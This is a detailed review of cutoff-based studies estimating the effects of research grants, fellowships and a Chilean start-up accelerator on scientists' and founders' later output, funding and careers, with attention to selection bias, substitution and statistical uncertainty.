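The best-known cutoff study of these awards is *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2007), by the economists Jacob and Lefgren. They obtained NIH's records of F32 and R01 applications from 1980 to 2000, including unsuccessful ones, and later published the fellowship and grant results as separate journal articles.

NIH had no single cutoff score, so Jacob and Lefgren calculated one for each institute, year and type of award, using smaller units within institutes for R01s. The cutoff was the score of the last application that would have won if the institute had funded strictly in order of score. If an institute awarded 60 fellowships, for example, the cutoff was in effect the 60th best score. Jacob and Lefgren then subtracted the relevant cutoff from each score and pooled the adjusted scores.

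Suppose this institute skipped the applicant ranked 58th and funded the one ranked 63rd. Staff may have known something about the two people that the scores did not capture, so comparing those who received fellowships with those who did not would bring back selection bias. Jacob and Lefgren instead compared applicants by whether their scores fell above or below the cutoff, which kept the 58th applicant among the winners and the 63rd among the losers. They then divided the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in the probability of receiving a fellowship (the first stage). For F32s, the first stage was only 34 percentage points, partly because some winners declined the fellowship for another job.

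Rejected R01 applicants often revise their proposals and apply again, so Jacob and Lefgren counted anyone who eventually won funding for the same proposal as a grant holder. Of the applications on the losing side of the cutoff, 48% eventually succeeded. (The text of the working paper gives 24%, but only the 48% in its table of results fits the overall success rate of 72%.) Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of eventual funding by just 16 percentage points. To gain precision, they also used the change in slope at the cutoff, because a better score improves the eventual chances of applicants on the losing side but makes little difference to those on the winning side.

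Publications were also hard to match to applicants, because the database listed authors by surname and initials, and 1,662 different people named Smith had applied to NIH. Jacob and Lefgren kept only applicants whose surname belonged to ten or fewer NIH applicants. This removed more than half the sample, leaving 13,462 F32 and 54,742 R01 applications. They checked about 2,000 people by hand to estimate how many wrong matches remained. They also dropped 5,089 R01 applications from institutes and years in which more than a tenth of the decisions departed from score order, so the R01 results describe the parts of NIH that followed their scores most closely.

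### About one extra paper in five years

The table gives the number of extra papers associated with each award in the five years after application, with standard errors in brackets.

| | F32 fellowship | R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Average papers of unsuccessful applicants | 4.56 | 14.50 |
| Raw gap between winners and losers | 0.83 (0.10) | 2.58 (0.19) |
| Ordinary regression | 0.65 (0.10) | 1.18 (0.14) |
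| Cutoff estimate | 0.86 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.98) |
| 95% interval for the cutoff estimate | 0.06 to 1.66 | −1.07 to 2.77 |

The ordinary regression compares winners and losers across the whole range of scores, holding constant the score, the institute, the year, and the applicant's background and earlier publications. These controls remove more than half of the raw R01 gap, which shows how much of it was selection bias. They remove much less of the F32 gap.

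An F32 fellowship led to about 0.86 more papers on a base of 4.56, or roughly 20% more. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) summarised the R01 result as one additional paper from a grant worth about $1.7 million, a 7% increase. The confidence intervals from the cutoff comparisons run from 1% to 36% for the F32 and from −7% to 19% for the R01. The F32 interval only just excludes zero. The R01 interval includes zero but makes a large increase in output unlikely.

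The cutoff estimates are close to those from ordinary regression. The difference is 0.22 papers for the F32 (standard error 0.41) and −0.33 for the R01 (standard error 1.09). This is only weak evidence that the regressions are unbiased, because the cutoff estimates are too noisy to rule out a bias of half a paper. The regressions probably do well here because NIH recorded the score that drove most decisions. An evaluator who had CVs but no scores could not expect the same agreement.

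F32 fellows had 39 more citations than unsuccessful applicants in the first five years, but controlling for the score cut this gap to 5. The cutoff estimate was 23, with a standard error of 29. The gain in papers may last, since the cutoff estimate for years six to ten was 1.2 papers on a base of 5.8, but this was significant only at the 10% level. For R01 holders, the clearest sign of a benefit was a gain of 0.60 first-author papers (standard error 0.33) on a base of 2.72.

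### How firm are the estimates?

Jacob and Lefgren included F32 applicants up to 100 points from the cutoff and R01 applicants up to 200 points away, which are very wide bands on a 400-point scale. The results therefore depend on how well a smooth curve describes the relation between scores and later output. For the F32, they tried narrower and wider bands and several kinds of curve. The estimates ranged from 0.66 to 1.91 papers, but the most flexible version had a standard error of 1.25. The evidence that the fellowship increased output is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

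They also checked whether applicants on either side of the cutoff had similar earlier records. In the five years before they applied, F32 recipients had an estimated 0.50 more papers (0.29). This could be chance, and the earlier measures of productivity did not differ significantly when tested together. Still, controlling for applicants' backgrounds and earlier work lowers the F32 estimate from 1.26 papers to the 0.86 in the table, so the narrow winners may have been slightly stronger to begin with.

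The R01 check went worse. Applicants who won because of the cutoff had published 5.5 fewer papers (2.2) over the previous ten years than comparable losers, and had received about $300,000 less from NIH. Without controls for applicants' background and record, the cutoff estimate is −2.3 papers. Jacob and Lefgren concluded that their cutoff estimate was probably too low and the regression estimate too high, with the true effect between them. That is plausible, but it makes the R01 result depend heavily on control variables. The result is better evidence against a large effect than for a gain of exactly one paper.

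### Does a fellowship lead to an independent career?

Winning an R01 is closer to what the F32 is meant to achieve than publishing papers is, because a postdoc can publish a good deal without becoming independent. The mentor may choose the questions, fund the work and put the postdoc's name on papers that others led. Some of the papers in a five-year count also come from the fellowship itself. To win an R01, often many years later, a scientist must propose a project, persuade reviewers and take charge of the work as principal investigator.

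Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, 2018) followed F32 applicants from 1996 to 2008 in NIH records up to 2015. They looked for NIH research project grants, which include the R01, at least four years after the fellowship application. They reported that the fellowship raised the chance of getting such a grant by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of getting an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

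These figures do not come from a cutoff comparison. Heggeness and colleagues judged that NIH institutes departed from score order too often for one, with about one decision in eight out of line. They used matching, which pairs each fellow with unsuccessful applicants who look similar on paper. Their main sample contained 9,276 fellows and 5,000 unsuccessful applicants. The estimates depend a good deal on what they matched on (in percentage points, standard errors in brackets):

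| How applicants were matched | Any research project grant | R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Not matched (raw gap) | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Institute, round and personal traits, but not the score | 8.2 (0.9) | 6.0 (0.8) |
| Score only | 4.0 (0.9) | 2.6 (0.8) |
| Score, institute and round | 4.4 (1.2) | 3.4 (1.1) |
| Score, institute, round and personal traits | 6.3 (1.0) | 4.6 (0.9) |

The 8.2-point estimate at the top of the published range comes from a matching method that ignored the review score. Heggeness and colleagues left the score out because it predicted awards so well that the method could no longer find similar applicants with and without awards. But omitting it leaves in much of the selection bias that matching should remove. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2023, gives lower ranges of 4.0 to 6.3 points for any research project grant and 2.6 to 4.6 for an R01. Both ranges match those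 in the last three rows of the table.

The row that matches on score, institute and round is probably the fairest comparison. Also matching on many personal traits makes it harder to find an unsuccessful applicant with nearly the same score, which may be why the estimate rises again in the last row. An effect of about 4 percentage points is substantial, since only 16.5% of the unsuccessful applicants later won a research project grant.

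Some selection bias could remain even after matching. Heggeness and colleagues argue that applicants are a fairly uniform group, and that institutes cannot select on qualities that they, like the researchers, do not observe. However, programme staff read whole applications and the reviewers' comments, which contain more information than the score and the traits in the database. If staff used that information to pick people with better prospects, the matched estimate is too high. But many unsuccessful applicants found other support for their training, so the estimate understates the value of a fellowship compared with no support.

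The fellowship seems to work mainly by keeping more people applying for grants. About 42% of fellows applied for at least one research project grant, against 29% of unsuccessful applicants. Among those who applied, 63% of fellows and 57% of the others eventually won one. Most of the raw 10-point gap in the share who won a grant therefore comes from the difference in application rates. These figures are unmatched, but in the matched comparisons fellows were also 7 to 10 points more likely to apply at least once.

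Jacob and Lefgren found weaker evidence that fellowships increase later funding. Fellows received about $48,500 more from NIH in years six to ten than unsuccessful applicants did, but the gap disappeared after controlling for the review score. Their regression estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of winning any NIH funding in those years by about 4 percentage points, similar to the matched estimates. Their cutoff estimate was less than one point, with an uncertainty of several points either way. The two studies are compatible with a modest effect on later grants, but the cutoff evidence for it is weak.

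Later grants also have drawbacks as an outcome. Grant reviewers may treat an earlier fellowship as a mark of quality, so an award could help someone win another without making them a better scientist. The measure also counts researchers who succeed in industry or at privately funded institutes as failures. The choice of outcome can change an evaluation's conclusion. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, an evaluation of a British early-career medical award, weighted winners and losers to look alike and found no detectable effect on papers or citations. But it estimated that the award raised research income by 0.6 standard deviations and income as principal investigator by 1.2.

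### The K awards

Nikaj and Lund (2019), in *The impact of individual mentored career development (K) awards*, studied awards between the F32 and the R01. Using NIH grant data from 1990 to 2016, they compared K01, K08 and K23 winners with K applicants whom NIH did not fund, and measured how many later won an R01, an equivalent grant or another research project grant. They combined regression discontinuity with other methods, so their study is closer to a true cutoff comparison than the matched F32 study is.

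The review *Trends in NIH-supported career development funding* reports that K award holders were 24.1% more likely to win one of these grants than researchers without the award. This is a relative increase, so it can't be compared directly with the percentage points for the F32. A 4-point gain on the F32 applicants' base rate of 16.5% is also a relative increase of about 24%, which suggests that the two kinds of award have effects of similar size.

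The same review reports that between 30% and 37% of K01, K08 and K23 holders won an R01 within seven years, depending on the award. If a K award raises the chance by 24.1% in relative terms, about 24% to 30% of them would have won one without it, a gain of 6 or 7 percentage points. This calculation mixes slightly different outcomes and years, so it shows only the likely order of magnitude. It also implies that most K holders who won an R01 would have done so without the K award.

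### Why do trainees gain more in percentage terms?

Jacob and Lefgren's cutoff estimates are almost identical in absolute terms, at 0.86 papers for the F32 and 0.85 for the R01. The proportional gains differ, at 19% and 6%, because R01 applicants publish three times as many papers to begin with. This difference of 13 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so the two percentages are too uncertain to rank with confidence.

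If the difference is real, one likely reason is that an F32 can affect whether someone does research at all. R01 applicants were 46 years old on average, and 78% had received NIH money in the previous five years. Most would have remained scientists whatever happened to one application. F32 applicants averaged 32, and nearly all were new to NIH funding. Jacob and Lefgren found that fellows were 8 percentage points more likely to publish anything in the next five years and 7 points more likely to publish at least five papers. These estimates assume that winning the award was unrelated to unmeasured ability. The cutoff estimates are 3 and 4 points and are not statistically significant, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. It is consistent with fellows being more likely to apply for grants later.

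Money may also do less for someone who already has a laboratory. An extra year of salary can give a new graduate time to finish a project, while a researcher with several grants may spend another one on work that was barely worth doing. Heggeness and colleagues put the total cost of a typical F32 at about $120,000 in 2016, so at Jacob and Lefgren's estimate each extra paper cost about $140,000, compared with about $2 million for the R01. The dollars are from different years and an R01 also trains students and postdocs, but neither point comes close to explaining a fourteenfold gap.

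### How far does other funding dilute the R01 result?

A scientist who loses an R01 can get money from another agency, a foundation, a university or a colleague, and this could hide a large effect. Suppose that a researcher who lost the R01 and replaced none of the money would publish seven fewer papers, about half the usual output. Replacing 88% of the lost support would shrink the measured loss to 0.85 papers. If nobody replaced any of the money, the same 0.85 would mean that $1.7 million buys less than one paper, and the cutoff estimate doesn't show which case is true.

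Jacob and Lefgren directly tested whether applicants who didn't win NIH grants replaced them with other funding. Winning an R01 reduced funding from the National Science Foundation, the other large federal funder of basic research, by about $22,000, or little more than 1% of the grant's value. This estimate doesn't include funding from foundations, universities or co-authors.

To capture these, they sampled 500 researchers from the three largest institutes and read the acknowledgements in their papers from three to five years after the application. Of the unsuccessful applicants' papers, 82% listed at least one source of funding and 57% listed NIH. Papers by R01 winners were 18 percentage points (5) more likely to mention NIH support, but only 1 point (4) more likely to mention any support. The typical paper listed more than two sources, so being turned down for one grant seldom left a published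 project without money.

This is good evidence that other funding was available, but it doesn't show how much of the lost money researchers replaced, because a small gift of laboratory materials and a million-dollar grant each count as one source. The sample also includes only published papers, so it leaves out projects that collapsed for lack of money. Substitution is probably a large part of why the R01 effect is small, but its share can't be estimated from the data.

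Jacob and Lefgren counted eventual awards, so people who resubmitted and won did not shrink the estimated effect. The estimate leaves these people out because the cutoff made no difference to whether they were eventually funded. It describes applicants who tried again and failed, or who never tried again. Some of them may have given up because they had other money, and so would have gained little from an R01. Jacob and Lefgren therefore suspected that the effect on all applicants near the cutoff was somewhat larger.

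The estimate could also be too low because unsuccessful applicants may benefit from winners' discoveries or join their projects. Rejection may change how hard people work, a possibility that Wang, Jones and Wang later studied among NIH applicants. A rejected scientist can replace an R01 with another grant because many others still exist. But if NIH stopped awarding R01s altogether, far more people would compete for the remaining money, and the loss of research could be much larger than one paper per applicant.

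## What did cutoff comparisons find for ERC grants, a Dutch mobility grant and a start-up accelerator?

Scientists whose NIH applications are rejected can often find money elsewhere, which may be one reason winning a grant seems to add so little. Researchers have since made cutoff comparisons for European Research Council (ERC) grants, for a Dutch grant that sends new PhDs abroad, and for a Chilean programme that brings start-up founders together for six months. Rejected applicants seem to have had many alternatives in Europe and few in Chile, so comparing the results helps show how much alternatives matter.

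### ERC grants

The European Research Council (ERC) runs Europe's largest competitive scheme for research grants, with a budget of €13.1 billion for 2014 to 2020. Its five-year grants include Starting Grants for early-career researchers and Advanced Grants for established ones. A panel of experts first judges a short proposal and the applicant's record, and about 30% of proposals get through. The panel then ranks the full proposals with the help of outside referees. The ERC funds each panel's proposals in ranked order until the money runs out, on average about halfway down the list.

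Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, obtained the rankings for all 9,057 applications that reached the second step between 2007 and 2013. They tracked the applicants' publications in the Scopus database until April 2021. After they excluded some smaller schemes and people they could not find, 6,777 applications remained, 3,683 successful and 3,094 unsuccessful. Everyone above the cutoff in these data got a grant and nobody below it did, so the design is sharp.

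The selection score is an applicant's rank, counted from the last funded place on that panel's list. The software usually set a bandwidth of three to eight places on each side of the cutoff. A bandwidth of five places includes 1,184 applicants for Starting Grants and 1,562 for Advanced Grants. These samples are large, but the second includes more than half of all Advanced Grant winners, some of whom were not especially close to losing.

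Narrow winners and near-miss applicants did not differ by a statistically significant amount in any of the nine years after applying, whether in total papers, papers in the top 1% and top 10% of journals, or two citation measures. One of the citation measures was the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

These null results don't rule out effects large enough to matter. Ghirelli and colleagues report the yearly estimates as charts, so the intervals given here are approximate. For Starting Grants, they run from about 10 fewer papers to somewhere between 10 and 15 more, so the data are compatible with an extra paper a year for nine years. The h-index could be up to about 4 points higher. For Advanced Grants, the intervals for papers run from about 80 fewer to slightly above zero. The tendency toward fewer papers probably has little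 to do with the grant, because narrow winners of Advanced Grants already had an estimated 20 fewer papers when they applied (95% interval −50 to 10).

A large benefit is less likely than the intervals suggest because of how Ghirelli and colleagues chose their sample. They removed 720 losing applications, about a fifth of all the losing ones, because the applicants won a later competition. They then renumbered the rankings, so if the applicant just below the cutoff in 2008 won in 2009, the next person down took her place on the 2008 list. People who win at the second attempt are probably stronger than those who never win, so removing them weakens the comparison group and makes the grant look better than it was. Jacob and Lefgren kept such people in their NIH study and counted them as grant holders.

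When Ghirelli and colleagues repeated the analysis for 11 fields and both types of grant, the only gains they found were in papers and the h-index for Starting Grants in physics. With five measures of output, that makes 110 comparisons, of which about five would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The physics result is therefore weak evidence of a real effect in that field.

### Gains for the top-ranked winners

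A cutoff comparison estimates a local effect, and the best-ranked winners may gain more or less than the last ones. To include them, Ghirelli and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over time:

effect = (winners after − winners before) − (rejected after − rejected before)

Suppose winners averaged 30 papers before the award and 80 nine years later, while rejected applicants went from 25 to 65. Winners gained 50 and rejected applicants 40, so the estimated effect is 10 papers. Any constant difference between the groups cancels out. The method assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of papers without the grant, which is a stronger assumption than the cutoff comparison requires.

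Ghirelli and colleagues compared ERC grant winners with the better-ranked half of the rejected applicants on each list. Nine years after the award, Advanced Grant holders had gained more papers, including more in the top 10% of journals. Starting Grant holders had gained more papers in the top 1% of journals and a higher h-index. The gains were clearest in chemistry, medicine, earth and space sciences, and two groups of social science and humanities panels. They usually took at least seven years to appear.

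Ghirelli and colleagues linked this result to the cutoff comparison by splitting the winners into two halves by rank. The lower-ranked half showed no significant gain in output or citations, while the upper half gained on nearly every measure. They concluded that the top-ranked winners accounted for the overall gains.

They consider the effect on top-ranked winners causal because the two groups' output had followed similar paths in the five years before they applied. But a panel also reads a plan for the next five years, and if reviewers can recognise an unusually promising project, the applicants they rank highest may be about to pull ahead even without the money. In addition, a significant gain in one half and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the effect differs between the halves. The second design makes it plausible that ERC grants help the strongest researchers most,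 which matters for judging a fellowship by its effect on marginal fellows. However, the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the null result at the cutoff.

### The Dutch Rubicon grant

The Dutch Research Council's Rubicon grant is closer to a fellowship. It covers salary, travel and research costs for a stay abroad of up to two years, and researchers must apply within a year of finishing their PhD. They can apply only once, which avoids the problem of rejected applicants winning later. Committees score applications from 1 (best) to 9, and only those scoring 3.4 or better are eligible. The council funds the best of these in each of three broad disciplines until the money for that round runs out.

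Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022), in *Getting off to a flying start?*, studied the 2,292 eligible applicants from 2005 to 2013, of whom 697 won. They ranked applicants within each round and discipline, then compared those up to four ranks on either side of the cutoff. This left 873 applicants who applied to go abroad, made up of 375 winners and 498 near misses. The table shows the estimates after adjusting for gender, discipline and earlier record. The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of each estimate.

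| Outcome five years after applying | Average for near-miss applicants | Estimated effect (standard error) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had stopped publishing | 14% | −0.8 points (4.2) | −9.0 to 7.4 |
| Papers | 9.5 | 1.0 (1.0) | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| Citation score (relative to field and year) | 1.68 | −0.15 (0.25) | −0.64 to 0.34 |
| New co-authors | 21.9 | −0.5 (3.2) | −6.7 to 5.8 |

None of the effects is significant, but the intervals are wide. The grant could have cut the share who stopped publishing from 14% to about 5%, or raised it to about 21%. The interval for papers runs from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 30%. The estimate of one extra paper is almost the same as the 0.86 that Jacob and Lefgren found for the NIH's F32 fellowship. Their result was statistically significant because its standard error was smaller, at 0.41.

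The Dutch results also depend somewhat on the bandwidth. When Non and colleagues included up to six ranks on either side of the cutoff, winners were 6.5 percentage points less likely to stop publishing (p = 0.003), although this was only borderline significant after adjusting for applicants' earlier records (p = 0.052). The gain in papers rose to about 1.5 (p = 0.07). These figures are less reliable than those in the table because a wider band includes less similar people, but they suggest a modest benefit is more likely than harm.

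Non and colleagues left out winners who declined the grant, often because they had a better offer. This could bias the estimate downwards, because near-miss applicants with equally good offers stayed in the comparison. A fuzzy design would have kept the decliners on the winning side and divided the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in the share of applicants who took the grant. The bias is probably small, since decliners had clearly better scores than rejected applicants and so tended to be further from the cutoff.

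Missing data could also have biased the estimates. The researchers could not match 12% of rejected applicants to a publication record, compared with about 5% of winners. The unmatched share did not jump at the cutoff, and counting all unmatched applicants as having left research did not change the conclusions.

### Substitution

Non and colleagues suggest that the rejected applicants found other ways to stay in research. Everyone in their data was good enough to fund, and the near-miss applicants were rejected only because the money ran out. Applicants this strong could often find another research post, in the Netherlands or abroad.

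This is substitution, and a simple formula shows how much it can shrink the measured effect. Let Δ be the fellowship's effect compared with no support at all. Let s be the share of near-miss applicants who find other support, and r the fraction of Δ that this support provides. If people who find alternatives would benefit from a fellowship as much as those who do not, then

measured effect = Δ(1 − sr)

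Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of staying in research by 20 percentage points compared with no support, and 80% of near-miss applicants find alternative support that is three quarters as effective. A cutoff study would then measure an effect of 20 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 8 points. That is a correct estimate of what the fellowship added for applicants who had those alternatives.

A funder deciding whether to pay for one more place needs the 8-point figure. A government deciding whether to support early-career researchers at all needs a figure closer to 20 points, since it might be removing the alternatives too. Near-miss applicants may also take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people. In that case the fellowship frees a job for someone else, so its benefit to the field is larger than the gap between winners and near-miss applicants.

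Dividing by the first stage does not correct for substitution, because the first stage measures only who joined the fellowship, not what the others did instead. With the right data, an analyst could define the treatment as any comparable support, and the first stage would then be the jump in the share of people who had it. This would recover Δ only if the alternatives were as good as the fellowship (r = 1).

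The Dutch study has no information on jobs or places of work, so Non and colleagues could not test their explanation. About 86% of the near-miss applicants were still publishing five years later, and most of them must have had a salary from somewhere, but we don't know how good their posts were or whether they involved moving abroad. Non and colleagues also suggest other possible reasons for the null result. Two years is short, and a winner may have to start looking for the next job within months of arriving, while a near-miss applicant who gets a longer post at home may be better placed. Papers and citations may also miss some benefits, such as ties between research groups.

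The ERC study has better evidence of substitution. Ghirelli and colleagues counted the different funding sources that applicants' papers acknowledged. Narrow winners' papers listed more EU grants than near-miss applicants' papers, as expected, since the ERC grant is itself an EU grant. But the total number of funding sources did not differ significantly, so rejected applicants apparently found national, regional or university funding instead. They may still have had much less money, because the count includes co-authors' grants and treats a small travel grant the same as a five-year award.

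The substitution explanation can also be tested in countries with few alternative funders. In their review of earlier work, Ghirelli and colleagues describe a grant for scientists in the former Soviet Union that led to about two extra papers in three years, at a time when little other money was available. A Chilean research grant that was practically the only national source of funding also led to about two extra papers, and a similar Argentine grant led to about one. These results fit the explanation, but the Argentine estimate does not come from a cutoff comparison, and the countries differ in many other ways.

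### Start-Up Chile

A business accelerator takes in a group of young companies for a fixed term and gives them some combination of money, office space, training and contacts. Start-Up Chile, which the Chilean government launched in 2010, offers founders about $40,000 and six months of shared office space in Santiago, without taking a share of the company. About 100 companies join each cohort. Two months in, they can compete for one of about 20 places in what the researchers call the entrepreneurship school.

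The start-up accelerator may be the most similar to MATS of the programmes studied with a cutoff design, since it offers a cohort, a stipend, an office and mentoring. But the mentoring is much lighter than at MATS. Founders in the school meet for 30 minutes once a month with staff, fellow founders and industry experts to set goals and report progress. They also represent the programme at public events and meet its prominent visitors, and the programme advertises them on its website.

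Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance*, used the two stages of selection to separate the effect of the school from that of the money. They studied 3,258 applicants to seven cohorts, 616 of whom took part. Three to five judges scored each application, and a private company ranked the applicants by average score. The government agency normally accepted the top 100, but it made exceptions and some founders declined. Ranking in the top 100 therefore raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points.

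Among all applicants, accelerator participants did better afterwards than non-participants. For example, they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to raise money, after adjusting for traits such as the founder's age and the company's earlier fundraising. But the cutoff comparison found no significant effect of the accelerator's money and office space on fundraising, staff numbers or survival.

To study the school, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee used judges' scores for founders' five-minute pitches. Staff had an informal rule of rejecting anyone who scored below 3.6. The school admitted 8% of founders scoring 3.1 to 3.5 and 54% of those scoring 3.6 to 4.0, and reaching the cutoff raised the chance of admission by an estimated 52 percentage points. This sample was much smaller, with 276 competitors from four cohorts, of whom 59 got in.

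Over the next few years, the school appeared to raise start-ups' chance of securing further investment by 21 percentage points and to triple the average amount they raised, from $37,000 to $112,000. It also appeared to double their average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8, but their survival rate did not change.

### How far to trust the Chilean results

The study found no evidence that money and office space help, but this is weak evidence that they have no effect. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee argue that their sample was large enough in most versions of the analysis, and that the estimates were often negative or close to zero. But the estimated effect is the jump in outcomes divided by a first stage of 16 points, which makes its standard error about six times as large as that of the jump. With that much noise, estimates could be expected to change sign from one version to the next whether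 or not the true effect is zero.

The gains from the school are also uncertain. The p-value for further investment was 0.074, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 44 points. Removing a single influential company raised it to 0.115, and the result for employees was similarly fragile. Of the six main results, the other four did not depend on any one company. Narrow winners were also more likely to have raised money, mostly from family and friends, before they joined. The researchers adjusted for this, but an imbalance in something so close to the outcome casts some doubt on the comparison. (Leatherbee also sat on the programme's advisory board during the research.)

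Most of the other checks were reassuring. Scores did not bunch above 3.6, and neither founders nor judges knew the rule. Pitch scores also predicted later success poorly once the analysis allowed for the jump at the cutoff, which makes it less likely that founders just above the cutoff were simply better.

The effect is surprisingly large given how little mentoring founders received. The school began about two months into a six-month programme, so a founder probably had about four meetings, totalling two hours. Perhaps the deadlines and introductions mattered more than the mentoring time. Or investors may have taken selection for the school as a sign of quality, since the programme publicised those it chose. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee could not separate this certification effect from the gain in skill, and the same difficulty arises with MATS alumni who credit the programme with improving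 their CV.

Subtracting one Chilean estimate from the other also doesn't give the value of training alone. The estimate for money comes from comparing applicants who only just got into the programme with those who just missed out, while the estimate for the school comes from comparing founders already in the programme. Those founders had all received the money and office space, so the second estimate measures what the school added to that support. The school might do less for founders who had no money to live on while they built their company.

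### Comparing the programmes

| | ERC grants | Rubicon grant | Start-Up Chile: money and office | Start-Up Chile: school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Early-career and established researchers | New PhDs | Founders, aged 30 on average | Founders already in the programme |
| What near-miss applicants had instead | A similar number of funding sources | Probably other research posts | Rarely another accelerator | The same money and office |
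| Main outcomes | Papers, citations | Papers, citations, still publishing | Money raised, staff, survival | Money raised, staff, survival |
| Follow-up | Up to 9 years | 5 years | Up to 4.75 years | Up to 4.75 years |
| First stage | 100 points | 100 points, without decliners | 16 points | 52 points |
| Result at the cutoff | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect, very noisy | Large gains, some of them fragile |

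Substitution explains part of this pattern. The only clear gains came from the school, whose rejected applicants had money but no obvious way to get the same mentoring and publicity. Losing ERC applicants had other funders, and they kept up with the narrow winners. Substitution explains the results for Start-Up Chile's money and office space less well. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found that only 2% of rejected applicants got financing from another accelerator, which should have made an effect easier to see. The money may have done little for these companies, or the weak first stage may have hidden its effect. Rejected founders could also have replaced the money from savings, family or private investors, which the 2% figure does not include.

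Differences in career stage are harder to interpret. The NIH estimates suggested that trainees gain more than established scientists in percentage terms. The ERC study found no significant gain in output at the cutoff for either group, but its intervals for Starting Grants are too wide to rule out a worthwhile gain. The Rubicon applicants were the least experienced, and their estimated gain in papers was about 11%, compared with 19% for the F32. Both figures are uncertain enough that the true gains could easily be equal, so career stage does not explain why only one of these studies reported an effect.

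The choice of outcome matters at least as much. In Chile, the school had no detectable effect on whether companies survived but apparently a large one on how much money they raised. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee suggest that founders can keep a company alive by persistence, while growth depends more on skills and contacts. An evaluator who had measured only survival would have found no effect. Measuring only whether new PhDs stay in research may also miss real effects. Only 14% of near-miss Rubicon applicants left research, so even a grant that kept every recipient in research could have raised the share who stayed by no more than 14 points.

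## Do near-miss applicants later fall behind or pull ahead?

Two studies followed near-miss applicants for about a decade and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In the Netherlands, narrow winners of an early-career grant later received more than twice as much research money as near misses. In the United States, junior scientists who just missed an NIH grant were more likely to drop out, but those who stayed produced more highly cited work than narrow winners did. A third team repeated both analyses with data from six funders. Their results suggest that rejection appears to help largely because the comparison includes only the people who carried on.

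### The Matthew effect

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists who already have recognition attract more of it, and he called this the Matthew effect. Selection bias makes the effect hard to test without comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the Veni, a €250,000 grant for recent PhDs, awarded by the council that also runs the Rubicon scheme. Every winner scored higher than every loser, so the design is sharp. They ranked applicants by distance from the cutoff and compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

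| Later outcome | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Narrow winners of the Veni later won more money than narrow losers in four large Dutch and European competitions, not counting the Veni itself. They were about €40,000 ahead after four years and €180,000 ahead after eight. Applicants with neighbouring ranks on the same side of the cutoff did not differ significantly in later funding, so the gap at the cutoff is unlikely to reflect ability.

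Papers, citations and the h-index showed no jump at the cutoff, so winning did not seem to improve the research. Narrow winners therefore probably did not get their later grants by publishing more. Bol and colleagues suggest instead that reviewers may treat an earlier grant as a sign of quality, and that near-miss applicants may stop entering competitions. They report that near misses chose to apply less often, and that leaving academia or the country does not explain the difference in application rates.

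By a rough calculation from the table, the difference in application rates explains between a third and a half of the 16-point gap. Among those who applied for the mid-career grant, about 44% of narrow winners won it (26 out of 59), against 25% of near misses (10 out of 40). If near misses had applied as often as winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which closes 5 points of the gap. At the winners' success rate, the extra applications would close about 8 points. The rest of the gap could come from reviewers' preferences, or from better proposals by people who had more time and money to prepare them.

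### The early-career setback effect

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, examined applications for NIH's R01 grant between 1990 and 2005. They kept only scientists who had first applied to NIH within the previous three years. For each review group and year, they set the cutoff at the third-worst score that won funding. They had 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses within 5 points of the cutoff on NIH's 400-point scale. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten characteristics measured before the decision, including earlier papers and citations.

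Near misses left the NIH system more often than narrow winners. Wang and colleagues counted scientists as active if they applied for or received an NIH grant after the period under study. The active share was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses one year after the decision and 11.8 points lower after seven years. A fuzzy design, which allows for grants awarded out of score order, implied that a near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by 12.6 points.

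Among applicants who stayed active, near misses published as many papers as narrow winners, and more of their papers were hits, meaning the 5% most cited in their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% for narrow winners, and a similar gap appeared in years six to ten. Using the fuzzy design, Wang and colleagues estimated that a near miss raised the hit rate over the whole decade by 6.1 points (p = 0.041). They concluded that an early setback seems to improve the later work of people who persevere.

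The evidence is weaker when each scientist counts once. The comparison of 16.1% with 13.3% pools all the papers in each group (p < 0.001), so prolific authors count many times, and papers by the same person tend to do similarly well. Near misses who stayed active published about two more hit papers per person (19%) over ten years, but this could be chance (p = 0.107). The fuzzy estimate was 3.6 more hit papers (p = 0.098).

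The near misses' 19% lead also excludes everyone who left NIH. Suppose that 80% of narrow winners and 68% of near misses stayed active, and that nobody who left published a hit paper. If the average number of hit papers per active winner is set to 100, the average per active near miss is 119. Multiplying by the shares who stayed gives 80 for all narrow winners and 81 for all near misses, so the lead nearly disappears. The shares are invented, and some of the people who left NIH surely kept publishing, but the example shows that a 19% lead among those who stayed is compatible with no lead among all who applied.

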